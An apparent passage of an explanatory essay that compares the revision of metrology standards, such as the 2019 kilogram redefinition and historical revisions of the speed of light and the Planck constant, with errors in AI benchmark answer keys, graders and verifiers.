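# What the revision of measurement standards teaches about ground truth in AI

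## What it means for a reference to be fixed

A reference is anything that people check other results against, such as a standard weight, the recommended value of a physical constant, or the answer key to an exam. Scientists in metrology, the science of measurement, have long experience of revising references they once treated as fixed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and evaluate systems by comparing their outputs with answers already marked as correct, which they call ground truth. In both fields, when a result and its reference disagree, someone has to decide which is wrong.

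*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, or standard set of test questions. The question concerns the angles between four stars as two observers see them, and asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The key gives −√2. GPT-5.6-Sol, a language model from OpenAI, answered 2 − √2 and was marked wrong. A reviewer found that the algebra behind the key was right but the last step of arithmetic was wrong. A reader can see that the key is wrong without knowing relativity, because a cosine never exceeds 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative, and the ratio cannot be −√2.

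Few disputes over a benchmark's answers are easy to settle. Ansari and colleagues asked doctoral students in physics to review 250 questions, from four benchmarks, on which automatic marking had rejected a model's answer. The reviewers attributed 143 of the rejections to a faulty question or key, 95 to marking software that failed to recognise a right answer, and 12 to the model's own mistakes. Nobody re-examined the 252 questions on which the marking had accepted the model's answer, and some of those answers may have matched a wrong key. The reviewers also found the decisions hard, even with a preliminary review by an AI system to consult. 196 of the questions had two reviewers, who disagreed on 56.

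*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experience with 50 unpublished research problems. The team first marked several answers from GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, as wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, the model's answers were right.

An answer key can still be right in most of the cases where models contradict it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics*, looked for errors in their own answer key by collecting reference answers that two language models had contradicted with the same alternative answer. They checked 157 of these by deriving the result independently, and confirmed an error in only 6. They had already audited the key once, and the models were small or mid-sized. Whether the key or the model is more likely to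 be wrong therefore depends on the quality of each, which can't be judged from the disagreement alone.

### Three ways to fix a reference

What a disagreement means also depends on how the reference came to be fixed: by stipulation, by agreed estimate or by release.

Unit definitions hold by stipulation. All units of the International System of Units (SI) now rest on seven constants to which an international conference has assigned exact numbers. One of them is the speed of light, so the metre is the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If two tape measures give different lengths for the same table, at least one tape is wrong, and the disagreement casts no doubt on the metre. If a physicist times a beam of light and gets 299,792,460 metres per second, the error must be in the clock, the ruler or the procedure. NIST's *SP 330*, the official SI text as the US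 National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes it, therefore gives the seven numbers no uncertainty. A stipulation can still be a poor choice even though it cannot be false, and this one depends on an assumption about the world, which *SP 330* postulates, that the constants themselves do not change.

The height of a mountain on a hiking map is an agreed estimate. Surveyors measured it, a mapping agency chose the best figure, and hikers treat that figure as settled. If a new survey comes out two metres lower, either the map or the survey may be wrong, because the mountain's actual height doesn't depend on either. Recommended values of physical constants are also estimates, so the responsible bodies publish an uncertainty with each. The best-known hard case is the gravitational constant G, which sets the strength of the attraction between masses. According to NIST, scientists have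 been trying to measure it for over 225 years and still don't know its exact value.

One document can contain both stipulated and estimated values. The *SI Brochure* (2019), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, stipulates exact values for seven constants and also gives an estimate in kilograms of the dalton, a unit for the masses of atoms. In August 2025 the bureau revised the dalton's value but left the seven constants unchanged.

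Answers at the back of a school textbook are fixed by release, which means that an error stays in every copy until the next printing. If a student's answer differs from the book's, either may be wrong. The answer key of an AI benchmark works in the same way. Its makers settle it on the day they publish, and they have a good reason not to change it afterwards, since two models' scores are comparable only if the same key was used for both. But publication adds no evidence that an answer is right. A key can be as wrong as any estimate, and it seldom includes uncertainties for individual answers that would warn users.

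In daily use, however, an answer key works like a definition. Under the marking rules of the star question, any answer that matched −√2 was correct, even though −√2 was false as a statement about angles. ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and notes that the term does not imply a consistent match with the real world. "Designated ground truth" is a clearer name for answers that an evaluation or training process treats as correct because someone decided they should be.

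Some questions need a stipulation before any answer can be true or false. Ansari and colleagues report a question from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, that asked for the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins without saying which of two common conventions for writing a spin applied. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the question had no single right answer until an expert repaired it by picking one.

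### The vocabulary of measurement

A definition needs a realization before people can measure with it. A realization is an experiment that turns the definition into a standard people can compare things against. A laboratory can realize the metre with light and a good clock, for example, and its result will have some uncertainty although the definition has none. NIST points out that definition and realization coincide when the unit is an object, as the kilogram was before the redefinition of 2019. Until then, a particular metal cylinder had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition. That arrangement is simple, but somebody can lose or damage the object, and it can change. When the definition and realization are separate, laboratories can build better realizations without changing the definition.

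Measurements go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. Suppose that someone weighs the same bag of flour repeatedly on a kitchen scale. Each reading can be written as

reading = true mass + offset + scatter.

The scatter is random error, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines as the component of error that varies unpredictably between repeated measurements. The offset is systematic error, which JCGM defines as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging reduces only the scatter. If single readings have a standard deviation of 4 grams, the average of *n* independent readings has a standard deviation of 4/√*n* grams, so 16 readings bring it down to 1 gram. If the scale also reads 5 grams too high because its owner zeroed it badly, averaging leaves that offset unchanged, however many readings the owner takes. The owner can't detect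 the offset from the readings alone and has to compare them with something else.

A wrong entry in an answer key acts like the badly zeroed scale. On PHYBench, another of the physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues let GPT-5.6-Sol try each of 100 questions up to five times. The grader rejected every attempt on 56 of them. The reviewers blamed the model for 3 of those failures, the question or key for 13 and the grader for 40. More attempts can even out a model's luck, but they can't correct errors in the question, key or grader.

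Metrologists state how far off a result may be as a standard uncertainty, the estimated standard deviation of the result. For example, NIST's *Newtonian constant of gravitation* lists the recommended value of G as 6.67430(15) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². The digits in parentheses are the standard uncertainty in the last digits of the value, so 15 stands for 0.00015, and the interval one standard uncertainty either side of the value runs from 6.67415 to 6.67445 (times 10⁻¹¹). Dividing the uncertainty by the value gives the relative standard uncertainty, here about 22 parts in a million.

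According to NIST's *Standard Uncertainty and Relative Standard Uncertainty*, we can be about 68% confident that such an interval contains the true value if the distribution of plausible values is roughly normal (a bell curve) and the stated uncertainty is itself a reliable estimate. Even then, roughly one interval in three misses the true value. The second condition is more troublesome, because the estimate cannot include a systematic error that nobody suspects.

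A stated uncertainty also lets people judge a disagreement. If a new, independent measurement of G came out at 6.67460(15), it would differ from the recommended value by 0.00030. The uncertainty of that difference is √(0.00015² + 0.00015²), or about 0.00021, so the gap is 1.4 times its own uncertainty, which is unremarkable. A result of 6.67530(15) would differ by nearly five times that uncertainty, and somebody would have to look for a mistake. Nobody can do this calculation with an answer key that gives only −√2.

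Calibration is the comparison that exposes an offset. JCGM describes it in two steps. With the kitchen scale, the owner first puts on a standard weight of 1,000 grams and sees 1,005 grams, which establishes how the display relates to the standard. The owner then uses that relation to correct later readings. Somebody must also have calibrated the standard weight against a better one, and so on up to a realization of the kilogram. A result is traceable when this chain of calibrations is unbroken and documented, with each link contributing to the uncertainty. If the contributions are independent, their squares add, so uncertainties of 3 and 4 milligrams give a total of 5 milligrams rather than 7.

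The notes to the definition in JCGM's *metrological traceability* require anyone who specifies a reference to include the time at which it entered the chain, since references change. They also state that traceability does not ensure an absence of mistakes. The vocabulary is open to revision too, and a draft of a new version, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was out for public comment until July 2026.

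### What AI verifiers check, and against what

An AI verification system, or verifier, judges whether an output or a claim is correct. It may be a language model, an ordinary program or a combination of the two.

A *fact-checker* takes a statement such as "the Danube flows through Vienna", looks for evidence in a collection of documents, and labels the statement as supported, refuted or undecided. Its developers test it on statements that people have already labelled, and they use those labels as the ground truth.

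An *answer grader* compares a final answer with a reference answer, which serves as the ground truth. Some graders follow rules. PHYBench's grader, for example, scores how much two formulas differ in form, and it gave no credit for P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18, although the two are equal. Other graders use a language model to judge whether the answers agree, which handles differences in notation better but introduces the model's own errors. Chandra and colleagues avoided the choice by rewriting their questions to have numerical answers. Because a grader can fail even when the key is right, a rejection may result from an error in the answer, the key or the grader.

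A *software test suite* runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected outputs that programmers specified. The tests are the ground truth, but they can pass a faulty program if none of them covers the fault, or fail a sound one if they check for a detail that wasn't in the task description.

A *reward signal* is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The ground truth may be an answer key, a test suite or people's judgments of which of two answers is better. An error in this reference then affects what the model learns as well as its score. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimizing for flawed benchmarks risks reinforcing incorrect behavior and penalizing correct reasoning, though they did not run a training experiment to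 measure this.

Measurement institutes have started to apply their own standards to AI. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written by Keller, Steed and Bergman for the AI centre at NIST, says that many evaluations do not specify precisely what they measured and that some leave out error bars. It lists the proper use of AI systems as judges among the open questions. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, argues that the methods of traceability can carry over to the data and algorithms in AI systems. The laboratory plans to offer such testing, and the practical obstacles are considerable. Outsiders cannot trace a score to reference solutions they cannot see, and PHYBench has public solutions for only 100 of its 500 questions. CritPt has none, so its auditors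 had to solve the problems themselves.

### Three questions, and the evidence on them

People who build or rely on verifiers therefore face three questions. How should they treat designated ground truth when a capable system contradicts it? How should they revise it, and what should they do with scores based on the old version? And how much confidence can they place in a verifier because of its results on the reference its developers tested it on? If people trust a fact-checker because it agrees with 95% of a set of labels, their trust is inherited confidence, which is no better founded than the labels.

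The evidence is of several kinds. The kilogram is a detailed case history, but only one. Surveys of old values of constants and audits of answer keys count how often references turned out to be wrong, judged by later and better work. Careful laboratories have measured the gravitational constant, G, repeatedly over a long period, and their results still disagree. Controlled experiments test human experts, who supply much of the ground truth in AI, and operating records show what happens when an institution revises a reference. Inherited confidence is partly a mathematical question, and the mathematical results are exact but hold only under their assumptions about how the verifier's errors are related to the reference's errors.

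## How the 2019 redefinition changed which quantities are exact

The International Prototype of the Kilogram is the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram from 1889 until 20 May 2019. It is an alloy of nine parts platinum to one part iridium, about 39 millimetres in both diameter and height, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it outside Paris in a vault that needs three keys. Davis (2003) recounts in *The SI unit of mass* that metrologists weighed three new cylinders against the Kilogramme des Archives, a platinum standard from the end of the eighteenth century. They found no difference in mass between the old standard and the third cylinder, so they made that cylinder the prototype to keep the unit the same size. The old standard was later found to have lost about 430 micrograms in the 58 years before 1939, but by then the kilogram no longer depended on it.

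The prototype could not be wrong, because it alone defined the kilogram. If somebody had filed a milligram off it, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram. The mass of every other object, expressed in kilograms, would have risen by one part in a million, even though those objects had not changed. Metrologists had to settle when the prototype counted as the kilogram, since its surface picks up dirt from the air. Around 1990 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, interpreted the definition as the prototype's mass just after cleaning and washing by the BIPM's method.

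In 1927 Charles Guillaume of the BIPM extrapolated from the results so far and concluded that the definition would be stable to one part in 10⁸ (a hundred million) for 10,000 years. One part in 10⁸ of a kilogram is 10 µg. By 1989, most of the six official copies that shared the prototype's vault had gained about 50 µg relative to it. But weighing two cylinders against each other reveals only the difference between them:

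observed change = change in copy − change in prototype.

An observed change of +50 µg could mean that the copy gained 50 µg, that the prototype lost 50 µg, or that the copy lost 30 µg and the prototype lost 80 µg. Weighing more copies doesn't show which of these happened, because each copy adds another unknown.

Davis reports that 22 of 27 other prototypes had also gained mass relative to the prototype. A loss by one cylinder is a simpler explanation than a gain by 22, but the copies share an alloy and a cleaning method, so a common cause could have affected them all. The prototype was also unusual in having first been stored under a partial vacuum. Nobody had proposed a plausible mechanism for either a steady gain or a steady loss, and Davis could not exclude a drift of the whole set. Eleven years later, *The proposed new SI* (Schwartz and Borys, 2014) still described the question as open.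 Metrologists could answer it only by comparing the cylinders with a different kind of reference.

### The recalibration of 2014

Handling can damage a standard, so the BIPM rarely used the prototype. From 1992 it maintained the kilogram with ten working standards of the same alloy. Its staff compared these with one another, assumed that the ones that looked most stable had not changed, and adjusted the values of the others. This method could detect a standard that drifted away from the group, but not a loss of mass shared by the whole group.

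In 2014 the BIPM took the prototype out for the first time in more than twenty years. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, reports that every working standard had lost between 18 and 88 µg. As a result, the BIPM had been assigning values to other people's standards that were 35 µg too high. This error was five times the 7 µg uncertainty the BIPM had stated for its mass unit. Repeated weighings agreed to within about half a microgram, so imprecise weighing was not the cause.

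The official copies had changed by an average of only 1 µg relative to the prototype since the previous comparison. The divergence that had worried metrologists for decades had not continued, and the larger error was in the standards that the BIPM used every week.

The standards that staff had weighed most often had lost the most mass, which suggested wear. The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), which advises the CIPM, discussed this in February 2015. According to the CCM's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015), Estefanía de Mirandés of the BIPM had fitted several models to 546 comparisons from 1992 to 2013. The preferred model related each standard's loss to how many times staff had put it on each balance. The model fitted best if the wear began in 2004, and the BIPM had modified one of its balances in July of that year. The committee also heard that Lars Nielsen,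 a Danish metrologist, had noticed a possible problem earlier, in work that was only then being published.

Carl Williams of NIST objected that the corrected values, with a stated uncertainty of 3 µg, ignored the differences between the models, which de Mirandés put at 17 µg. The BIPM's director, Martin Milton, replied that including them would have made the error look insignificant, and he was sure it was real. That is a weak reason for leaving out an uncertainty. The total offset of 35 µg was secure because it came from direct comparison with the prototype, but how much of it belonged to each earlier year depended on the model. The model had also indicated that the drift nearly stopped after 2010, when the modified balance went out of service. But *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016* (de Mirandés, 2016) later reported that the most heavily used standards were still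 losing mass on a different balance, while two that the staff seldom used were stable.

The error had already passed down the chain of calibrations. In 2010, NIST sent the American national prototype to the BIPM for the first time since 1999. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) reports that the prototype's measured value had risen by 45 µg, and that the value of its check standard, sent in 2011, had risen by 53 µg. NIST had not noticed a problem because its own cylinders still agreed with one another. Kubarych and Abbott wrote before the BIPM found its error, but the corrections it later issued account for much of the change. According to *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, a notice from PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, these corrections run in a roughly straight line from about −4 µg for calibrations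 in 2003 to −35 µg for 2013. Interpolating gives about −26 µg for 2010, so more than half of the American prototype's apparent gain came from the reference. Dirt may explain the rest, since nobody had washed the cylinder before the 2010 weighing and Davis found that unwashed prototypes gained a median of 1.9 µg a year, though with wide scatter.

The BIPM updated the certificates it had issued for one-kilogram standards from 2003 through 2013. CIPM (2015) asked national institutes to base future calibrations on the new values and to decide which customers they needed to inform. It also decided to leave the published results of comparisons between laboratories uncorrected. PTB offered free replacement certificates for its most accurate calibrations of the previous five years, and advised customers with older certificates to have their weights recalibrated. These steps were possible because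 the certificates had dates and named the standards behind them, and because the BIPM had kept a log of its weighings. Kubarych and Abbott, who could not date the change in the American prototype, had concluded that NIST could not correct its earlier calibrations.

### The conditions for a new definition

In 1999 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, in which the member states vote on the SI, asked for experiments to link the kilogram to a constant of nature. Metrologists settled on the Planck constant, *h*, which relates the energy of a particle of light to its frequency. The unit of *h* is the kilogram times the square metre per second. Since the metre and the second were already defined without reference to the kilogram, choosing a number for *h* would determine the size of the kilogram.

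Stock describes the plan, in which laboratories would first measure *h* in terms of the old kilogram and the General Conference would then declare the resulting number exact. Any error in the measurement would change the size of the unit. If the chosen number were too high by one part in 10⁷, the kilogram would have to be smaller by the same proportion, or 100 µg, because the constant itself doesn't change. Every existing weight would then have a mass 100 µg too large per kilogram.

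Fixing *h* too early could have caused practical problems. Its recommended value in 2010 was 6.62606957 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, and the value eventually fixed was 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴. If the General Conference had fixed the 2010 value, the kilogram would have become about 88 µg heavier. The laboratories that calibrate the most accurate class of commercial weights would have noticed the change, because their reference standards have uncertainties of 25 to 50 µg, according to Schwartz and Borys.

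CCM (2013) therefore recommended four conditions. At least three independent experiments, using both available methods (the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere) between them, had to give consistent values of *h*, each with a relative standard uncertainty of no more than 5 parts in 10⁸. At least one of those results had to have an uncertainty of no more than 2 parts in 10⁸. Everyone's mass standards had to be compared with the prototype as directly as possible. Laboratories also had to show in advance that they could realize the new unit and pass it on to users.

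The requirement for comparison with the prototype proved more important than its drafters could have known. All the experiments used masses that the BIPM had calibrated, and an offset of 35 µg on a kilogram is 3.5 parts in 10⁸, more than the target uncertainty of the best experiment. A shared calibration error of that size would have shifted both methods' results in the same direction, so they could have agreed on a wrong value. The BIPM sent corrections to the laboratories concerned in December 2014.

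Agreement between measurements was harder to get. In 2014, Schwartz and Borys could list only two published results with uncertainties below 5 parts in 10⁸, one from NIST's balance and the other from an international project that used silicon spheres. The results differed by 17 parts in 10⁸. Their stated uncertainties, 3.6 and 3.0 parts in 10⁸, gave the difference an uncertainty of 4.7 parts in 10⁸. The difference was 3.6 times that, so at least one group had missed a source of error. Later that year, the General Conference decided that the data were not yet robust enough.

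### Two routes from a mass to the Planck constant

A Kibble balance, which its inventor Bryan Kibble called a watt balance, compares the weight of an object with an electromagnetic force. The object hangs from a coil of wire in a magnetic field. In the first stage, the operators pass a current *I* through the coil until the magnetic force holds the object up. If the field has strength *B* and the wire has length *L*, then

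*mg* = *BLI*,

where *m* is the mass and *g* is the local acceleration due to gravity. Nobody can measure *B* and *L* well enough to use this equation directly. The operators therefore remove the object, move the same coil through the same field at a speed *v*, and measure the voltage *U* that appears across it:

*U* = *BLv*.

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates *BL* and leaves *mgv* = *UI*, which equates mechanical with electrical power.

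The Planck constant comes in through the electrical measurements. A Josephson junction, which consists of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them, produces a voltage of *h*/2*e* times the frequency of the microwaves shining on it, times a whole number. Here *e* is the elementary charge, the size of the charge on an electron. A quantum Hall device, a thin semiconductor layer in a strong magnetic field, has a resistance of *h*/*e*² divided by a whole number. Electrical power is voltage squared divided by resistance, and (*h*/2*e*)² divided by *h*/*e*² is *h*/4, so the charge cancels out. The result is

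*m* = *h* × *n f*₁*f*₂ / (4*gv*),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are microwave frequencies and *n* is a known number that combines the whole numbers and any resistance ratio. Lasers and clocks supply the speed and the acceleration.

The silicon-sphere method counts atoms instead. A silicon crystal is a repeating pattern of cubes with eight atoms to each cube, so a sphere of volume *V* contains 8*V*/*a*³ atoms, where *a* is the length of a cube's edge. Experimenters measure the edge with X-rays and the sphere's diameter, which is about 90 millimetres, with lasers. An error of one nanometre in the average diameter would change the calculated mass of a one-kilogram sphere by about 33 µg. The experimenters also correct for surface oxide, missing atoms and the mixture of silicon isotopes. They then use the mass of a single silicon atom to get from the count to *h*. Spectroscopy gives the ratio of *h* to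 the mass of an electron, and other experiments give the ratio of the electron's mass to that of the atom.

The methods share few sources of error. A misaligned coil or a layer of oxide on the crystal sphere would affect one method but not the other. Their agreement is therefore much better evidence than agreement among ten platinum cylinders that had all been weighed on the same balances.

Either experiment can run in both directions. Before 2019, laboratories used a mass traceable to the prototype to measure *h*, and since then they have used the fixed value of *h* to measure mass. In *Scientists update four key fundamental constants* (2017), Peter Mohr of NIST compared this with how physicists stopped measuring the speed of light once its value was fixed and concentrated on realizing the metre instead.

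By 2017, results from both methods met the limits on uncertainty but still did not agree completely. CCM (2017) recommended going ahead with the redefinition, on the understanding that laboratories would use a consensus value until the results agreed.

### The special adjustment of 2017

The numbers came from a task group of CODATA, the Committee on Data of the International Science Council. The group normally revises its recommended values of the constants every four years. Each revision is a least-squares adjustment, which finds the set of values that best fits all the measurements, giving more weight to those with smaller uncertainties. The constants are connected by equations, so a measurement of one affects the best estimates of others.

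In 2017 the CODATA task group made a special adjustment of the constants for the new definitions, using papers accepted by 1 July. According to BIPM minutes from that September, the relative uncertainty of the Planck constant *h* was initially 6 parts in 10⁹. The measurements disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed, so the group enlarged those uncertainties, which raised the final figure to 10 parts in 10⁹. Newell (2018) gives the results and the exact values of *h*, the elementary charge *e*, the Boltzmann constant *k* (which relates temperature to energy) and the Avogadro constant *N*_A (the number of particles in a mole).

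Fixing the Boltzmann constant, *k*, also meant deciding how many digits to keep. BIPM minutes from earlier that year describe a consensus that the triple point of water, the temperature at which ice, liquid and vapour coexist, should remain at 273.16 kelvin. The best estimate of *k* was 1.38064903(51) × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Rounding it to 1.380649 moves the triple point by about six millionths of a kelvin, which is too little to detect. With one digit fewer, 1.38065, the shift would have been about 190 millionths of a kelvin, or about twice the uncertainty of the measurement.

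### What became exact and what became measured

On 20 May 2019, four constants became exact, and four quantities that had been exact acquired an uncertainty. The table gives the relative standard uncertainties at the changeover.

| Quantity | Before 20 May 2019 | From 20 May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Planck constant, *h* | measured, 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J s |
| Elementary charge, *e* | measured, 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ | exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ C |
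| Boltzmann constant, *k* | measured, 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ J/K |
| Avogadro constant, *N*_A | measured, 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³ per mole |
| Mass of the international prototype | exactly 1 kg | measured, 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Magnetic constant, μ₀ | exactly 4π × 10⁻⁷ H/m | measured, 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Triple point of water | exactly 273.16 K | measured, 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Molar mass of carbon-12 | exactly 12 g/mol | measured, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

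The redefinition moved two of the uncertainties from constants to quantities that had previously been exact. The relative uncertainty of 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ in the Planck constant *h* became the uncertainty of the prototype's mass, because the redefinition did not improve the experiments that link the two. In the same way, the uncertainty of the Boltzmann constant *k* became the uncertainty of the temperature of water's triple point.

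The magnetic constant, μ₀, sets the strength of the magnetic force between electric currents. It equals 2*h*α/(*ce*²), where *c* is the speed of light and α is the fine-structure constant, a pure number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Because *h*, *c* and *e* are all exact, the only uncertainty in μ₀ comes from α, which physicists know very precisely. The molar mass of carbon-12 also depends on α and on other well-measured quantities.

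The redefinition made some quantities more accurate without reducing any experimental error. Physicists had previously known these quantities only through a comparison with the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram, and they no longer needed that comparison. According to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, the change of units made the masses of particles in kilograms nearly a hundred times more accurate.

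The redefinition increased the stated uncertainties of existing mass standards. BIPM's *Note on the impact of the redefinition of the kilogram* instructed mass laboratories to keep the mass values on their existing certificates and to add 10 µg to the uncertainties by summing squares. An uncertainty of 3 µg became √(3² + 10²), or 10.4 µg, although the standard itself had not changed. The earlier figure was the uncertainty relative to the prototype, whose mass had no uncertainty by definition.

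### The electrical values of 1990

Electrical laboratories had handled a similar problem differently thirty years earlier. By the late 1980s, Josephson junctions and quantum Hall devices could reproduce a voltage or a resistance far more consistently than anyone could relate it to the SI volt and ohm, which depended on the kilogram. The CIPM therefore assigned conventional values, effective 1 January 1990, to the Josephson constant, 2*e*/*h* (483,597.9 gigahertz per volt), and the von Klitzing constant, *h*/*e*² (25,812.807 ohms). Laboratories everywhere calibrated their instruments with these numbers as though they were exact, and their results agreed.

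But the SI already had a volt and an ohm, so the two constants had true values in SI units, and the agreed numbers were estimates of them. Metrologists therefore treated the "1990 volt" and "1990 ohm" as separate units, used alongside the SI. The estimates turned out to be slightly off. Together they imply a value for *h*, and the CCM report shows that by February 2015 the silicon-sphere project and the Canadian Kibble balance had found *h* to be higher than this value by 197 and 189 parts in 10⁹, respectively. The value fixed in 2019 is higher by 196 parts in 10⁹.

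Measured voltages and resistances changed in 2019, when laboratories dropped the 1990 values. The exact numbers for *h* and *e* give a Josephson constant of about 483,597.848 gigahertz per volt, which raised the measured value of any given voltage by 107 parts in 10⁹. Measured resistances rose by about 18 parts in 10⁹. A standard previously assigned a value of 10 volts was now assigned 10.00000107 volts. The change was too small for most users to notice, but 29 years of worldwide agreement on the old values had not reduced it.

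The General Conference could make a number for *h* exact because it dropped the old definition of the kilogram at the same time, which let the kilogram take whatever size made the number true. No one could make the 1990 values exact in the same way while the SI volt and ohm kept their definitions. The same limit applies to an answer key when the terms in its questions have settled meanings. For example, no committee could make −√2 the right answer to the question about the four stars without changing what "cosine" means.

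Even where a stipulation is possible, it can be a poor choice. The General Conference could in principle have defined the kilogram by fixing the gravitational constant G instead of *h*. G's value would have been just as exact, but experiments determine G only to about 22 parts in a million, so the mass of every one-kilogram standard in the world would have become uncertain by about 22 milligrams. That is over two thousand times the uncertainty assigned to the prototype in 2019.

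## Surveys of past constants: how often stated uncertainties were too small

Physicists revised the recommended value of the Planck constant, *h*, many times before the 2019 redefinition. Comparing old estimates of *h* and other constants with later, better values shows how often the stated uncertainties were large enough to cover the difference.

### Birge's adjustment of 1929

Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, began the practice of recommending values in 1929, when he reviewed the published measurements of 31 constants. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) reconstructs how Birge handled two of them.

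Birge considered three measurements of the speed of light. Albert Michelson found 299,796 ± 4 km/s with a rotating mirror, Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey found 299,790 ± 10 km/s from electrical measurements, and Jean Mercier found 299,700 ± 30 km/s from waves along copper wires. The figures after the ± signs are probable errors, an older convention in which the true error is as likely as not to exceed the stated figure. Multiplying them by 1.48 converts them to standard uncertainties.

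Mercier's result conflicted with Michelson's and with Rosa and Dorsey's. Birge left out Mercier's result because of "uncertainties in the theory" behind it. He adopted Michelson's value, since including Rosa and Dorsey's result would hardly have changed it. He could instead have widened the uncertainties until all three results were compatible, but the recommended value would have been much less precise.

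He had results for the Planck constant from six methods, and they agreed. He averaged them, weighting each by the inverse square of its probable error, so a result with half the error counted four times as much. The average was (6.547 ± 0.008) × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds.

Birge did better where the evidence conflicted. Michelson's value for the speed of light was 3.5 km/s above the present value of 299,792.458 km/s, within its probable error. The average for *h* was 1.2% too low, an error nearly seven times its standard uncertainty.

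All six methods used the same value for the charge of the electron, *e*, so their agreement could not reveal an error in it. Physicists long took that value from Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment of 1912. According to *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986), Millikan's result was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. One of Birge's methods obtained *h*³ from a formula containing *e*⁵, so a 0.6% error in *e* became a 1% error in *h*.

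Grégis also plots the recommended values of *h* from 1941 onwards. They converge and their uncertainties shrink, but several times the error bars of the old and new values did not overlap, as happened between 1950 and 1952. One such case is weak evidence that physicists had understated their uncertainties, because two independent results with equal and correctly stated standard uncertainties will fail to overlap about 16% of the time. To show that they had, somebody had to count such cases and compare the count with what chance would produce.

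### The surprise index

Henrion and Fischhoff calculated a "surprise index" for the speed of light and a number of other constants. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, describe this index as the share of newer results that lie more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. If errors follow a bell curve and physicists state them correctly, the true value should lie within 2.3 standard deviations of the old result 98% of the time, so the index should be about 2%. Henrion and Fischhoff found indexes between about 10% and 40%.

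This scoring works only if the newer value is much more accurate than the older one. If both were equally uncertain, about 10% of the newer results would fall outside the older value's interval even if the stated uncertainties were correct. Henrion and Fischhoff used much more accurate later values, so this does not explain their result.

Like physicists, people who estimate quantities by judgment often understate their uncertainty. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when researchers ask experts or lay people for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time, the ranges typically miss it 20–45% of the time. Weather forecasters, who make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether each was right, do much better. A physicist who measures a constant may wait decades for a better value.

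Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of the speed of light shows measurements clustering around one value for years and then jumping to another, often many error bars away. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, gives the figures for the jump of the 1940s:

| Published | Source of the value | Speed of light, km/s | Difference from present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 | −18 |
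| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 | −21 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 | −21 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 | −16 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 ± 4 | −16 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 | +1 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 | +4 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 0 |

The uncertainty of 6 km/s in the first row was Birge's own estimate. Michelson's collaborators had taken almost 3,000 readings, most of them close to 299,774 km/s but some far from it. Birge treated the scattered readings as bad observations and took the uncertainty from the rest. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3 km/s. Using that as the uncertainty would have put the present value 1.4 standard deviations away instead of 3.1.

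People who used the recommended value in their work helped expose the error. During the Second World War, British engineers ran a radar system called Oboe, which located bombers by timing signals between the aircraft and two ground stations. They found systematic errors in their distances, and could remove most of them by using 299,787.6 km/s as the speed of light. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, found the same kind of discrepancy. He first checked his equipment and calculations for other faults, and only then calculated the speed of light from distances that surveyors had measured on the ground. He later learned that Mary Jane Camplair, working on the same problem for the Army Map Service, had obtained 299,792.3 km/s, almost exactly his figure.

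A few people interpreted the changing measurements differently. In 1955, Scientific American's *The Speed of Light* raised the possibility that the constant itself had changed in the previous 20 years.

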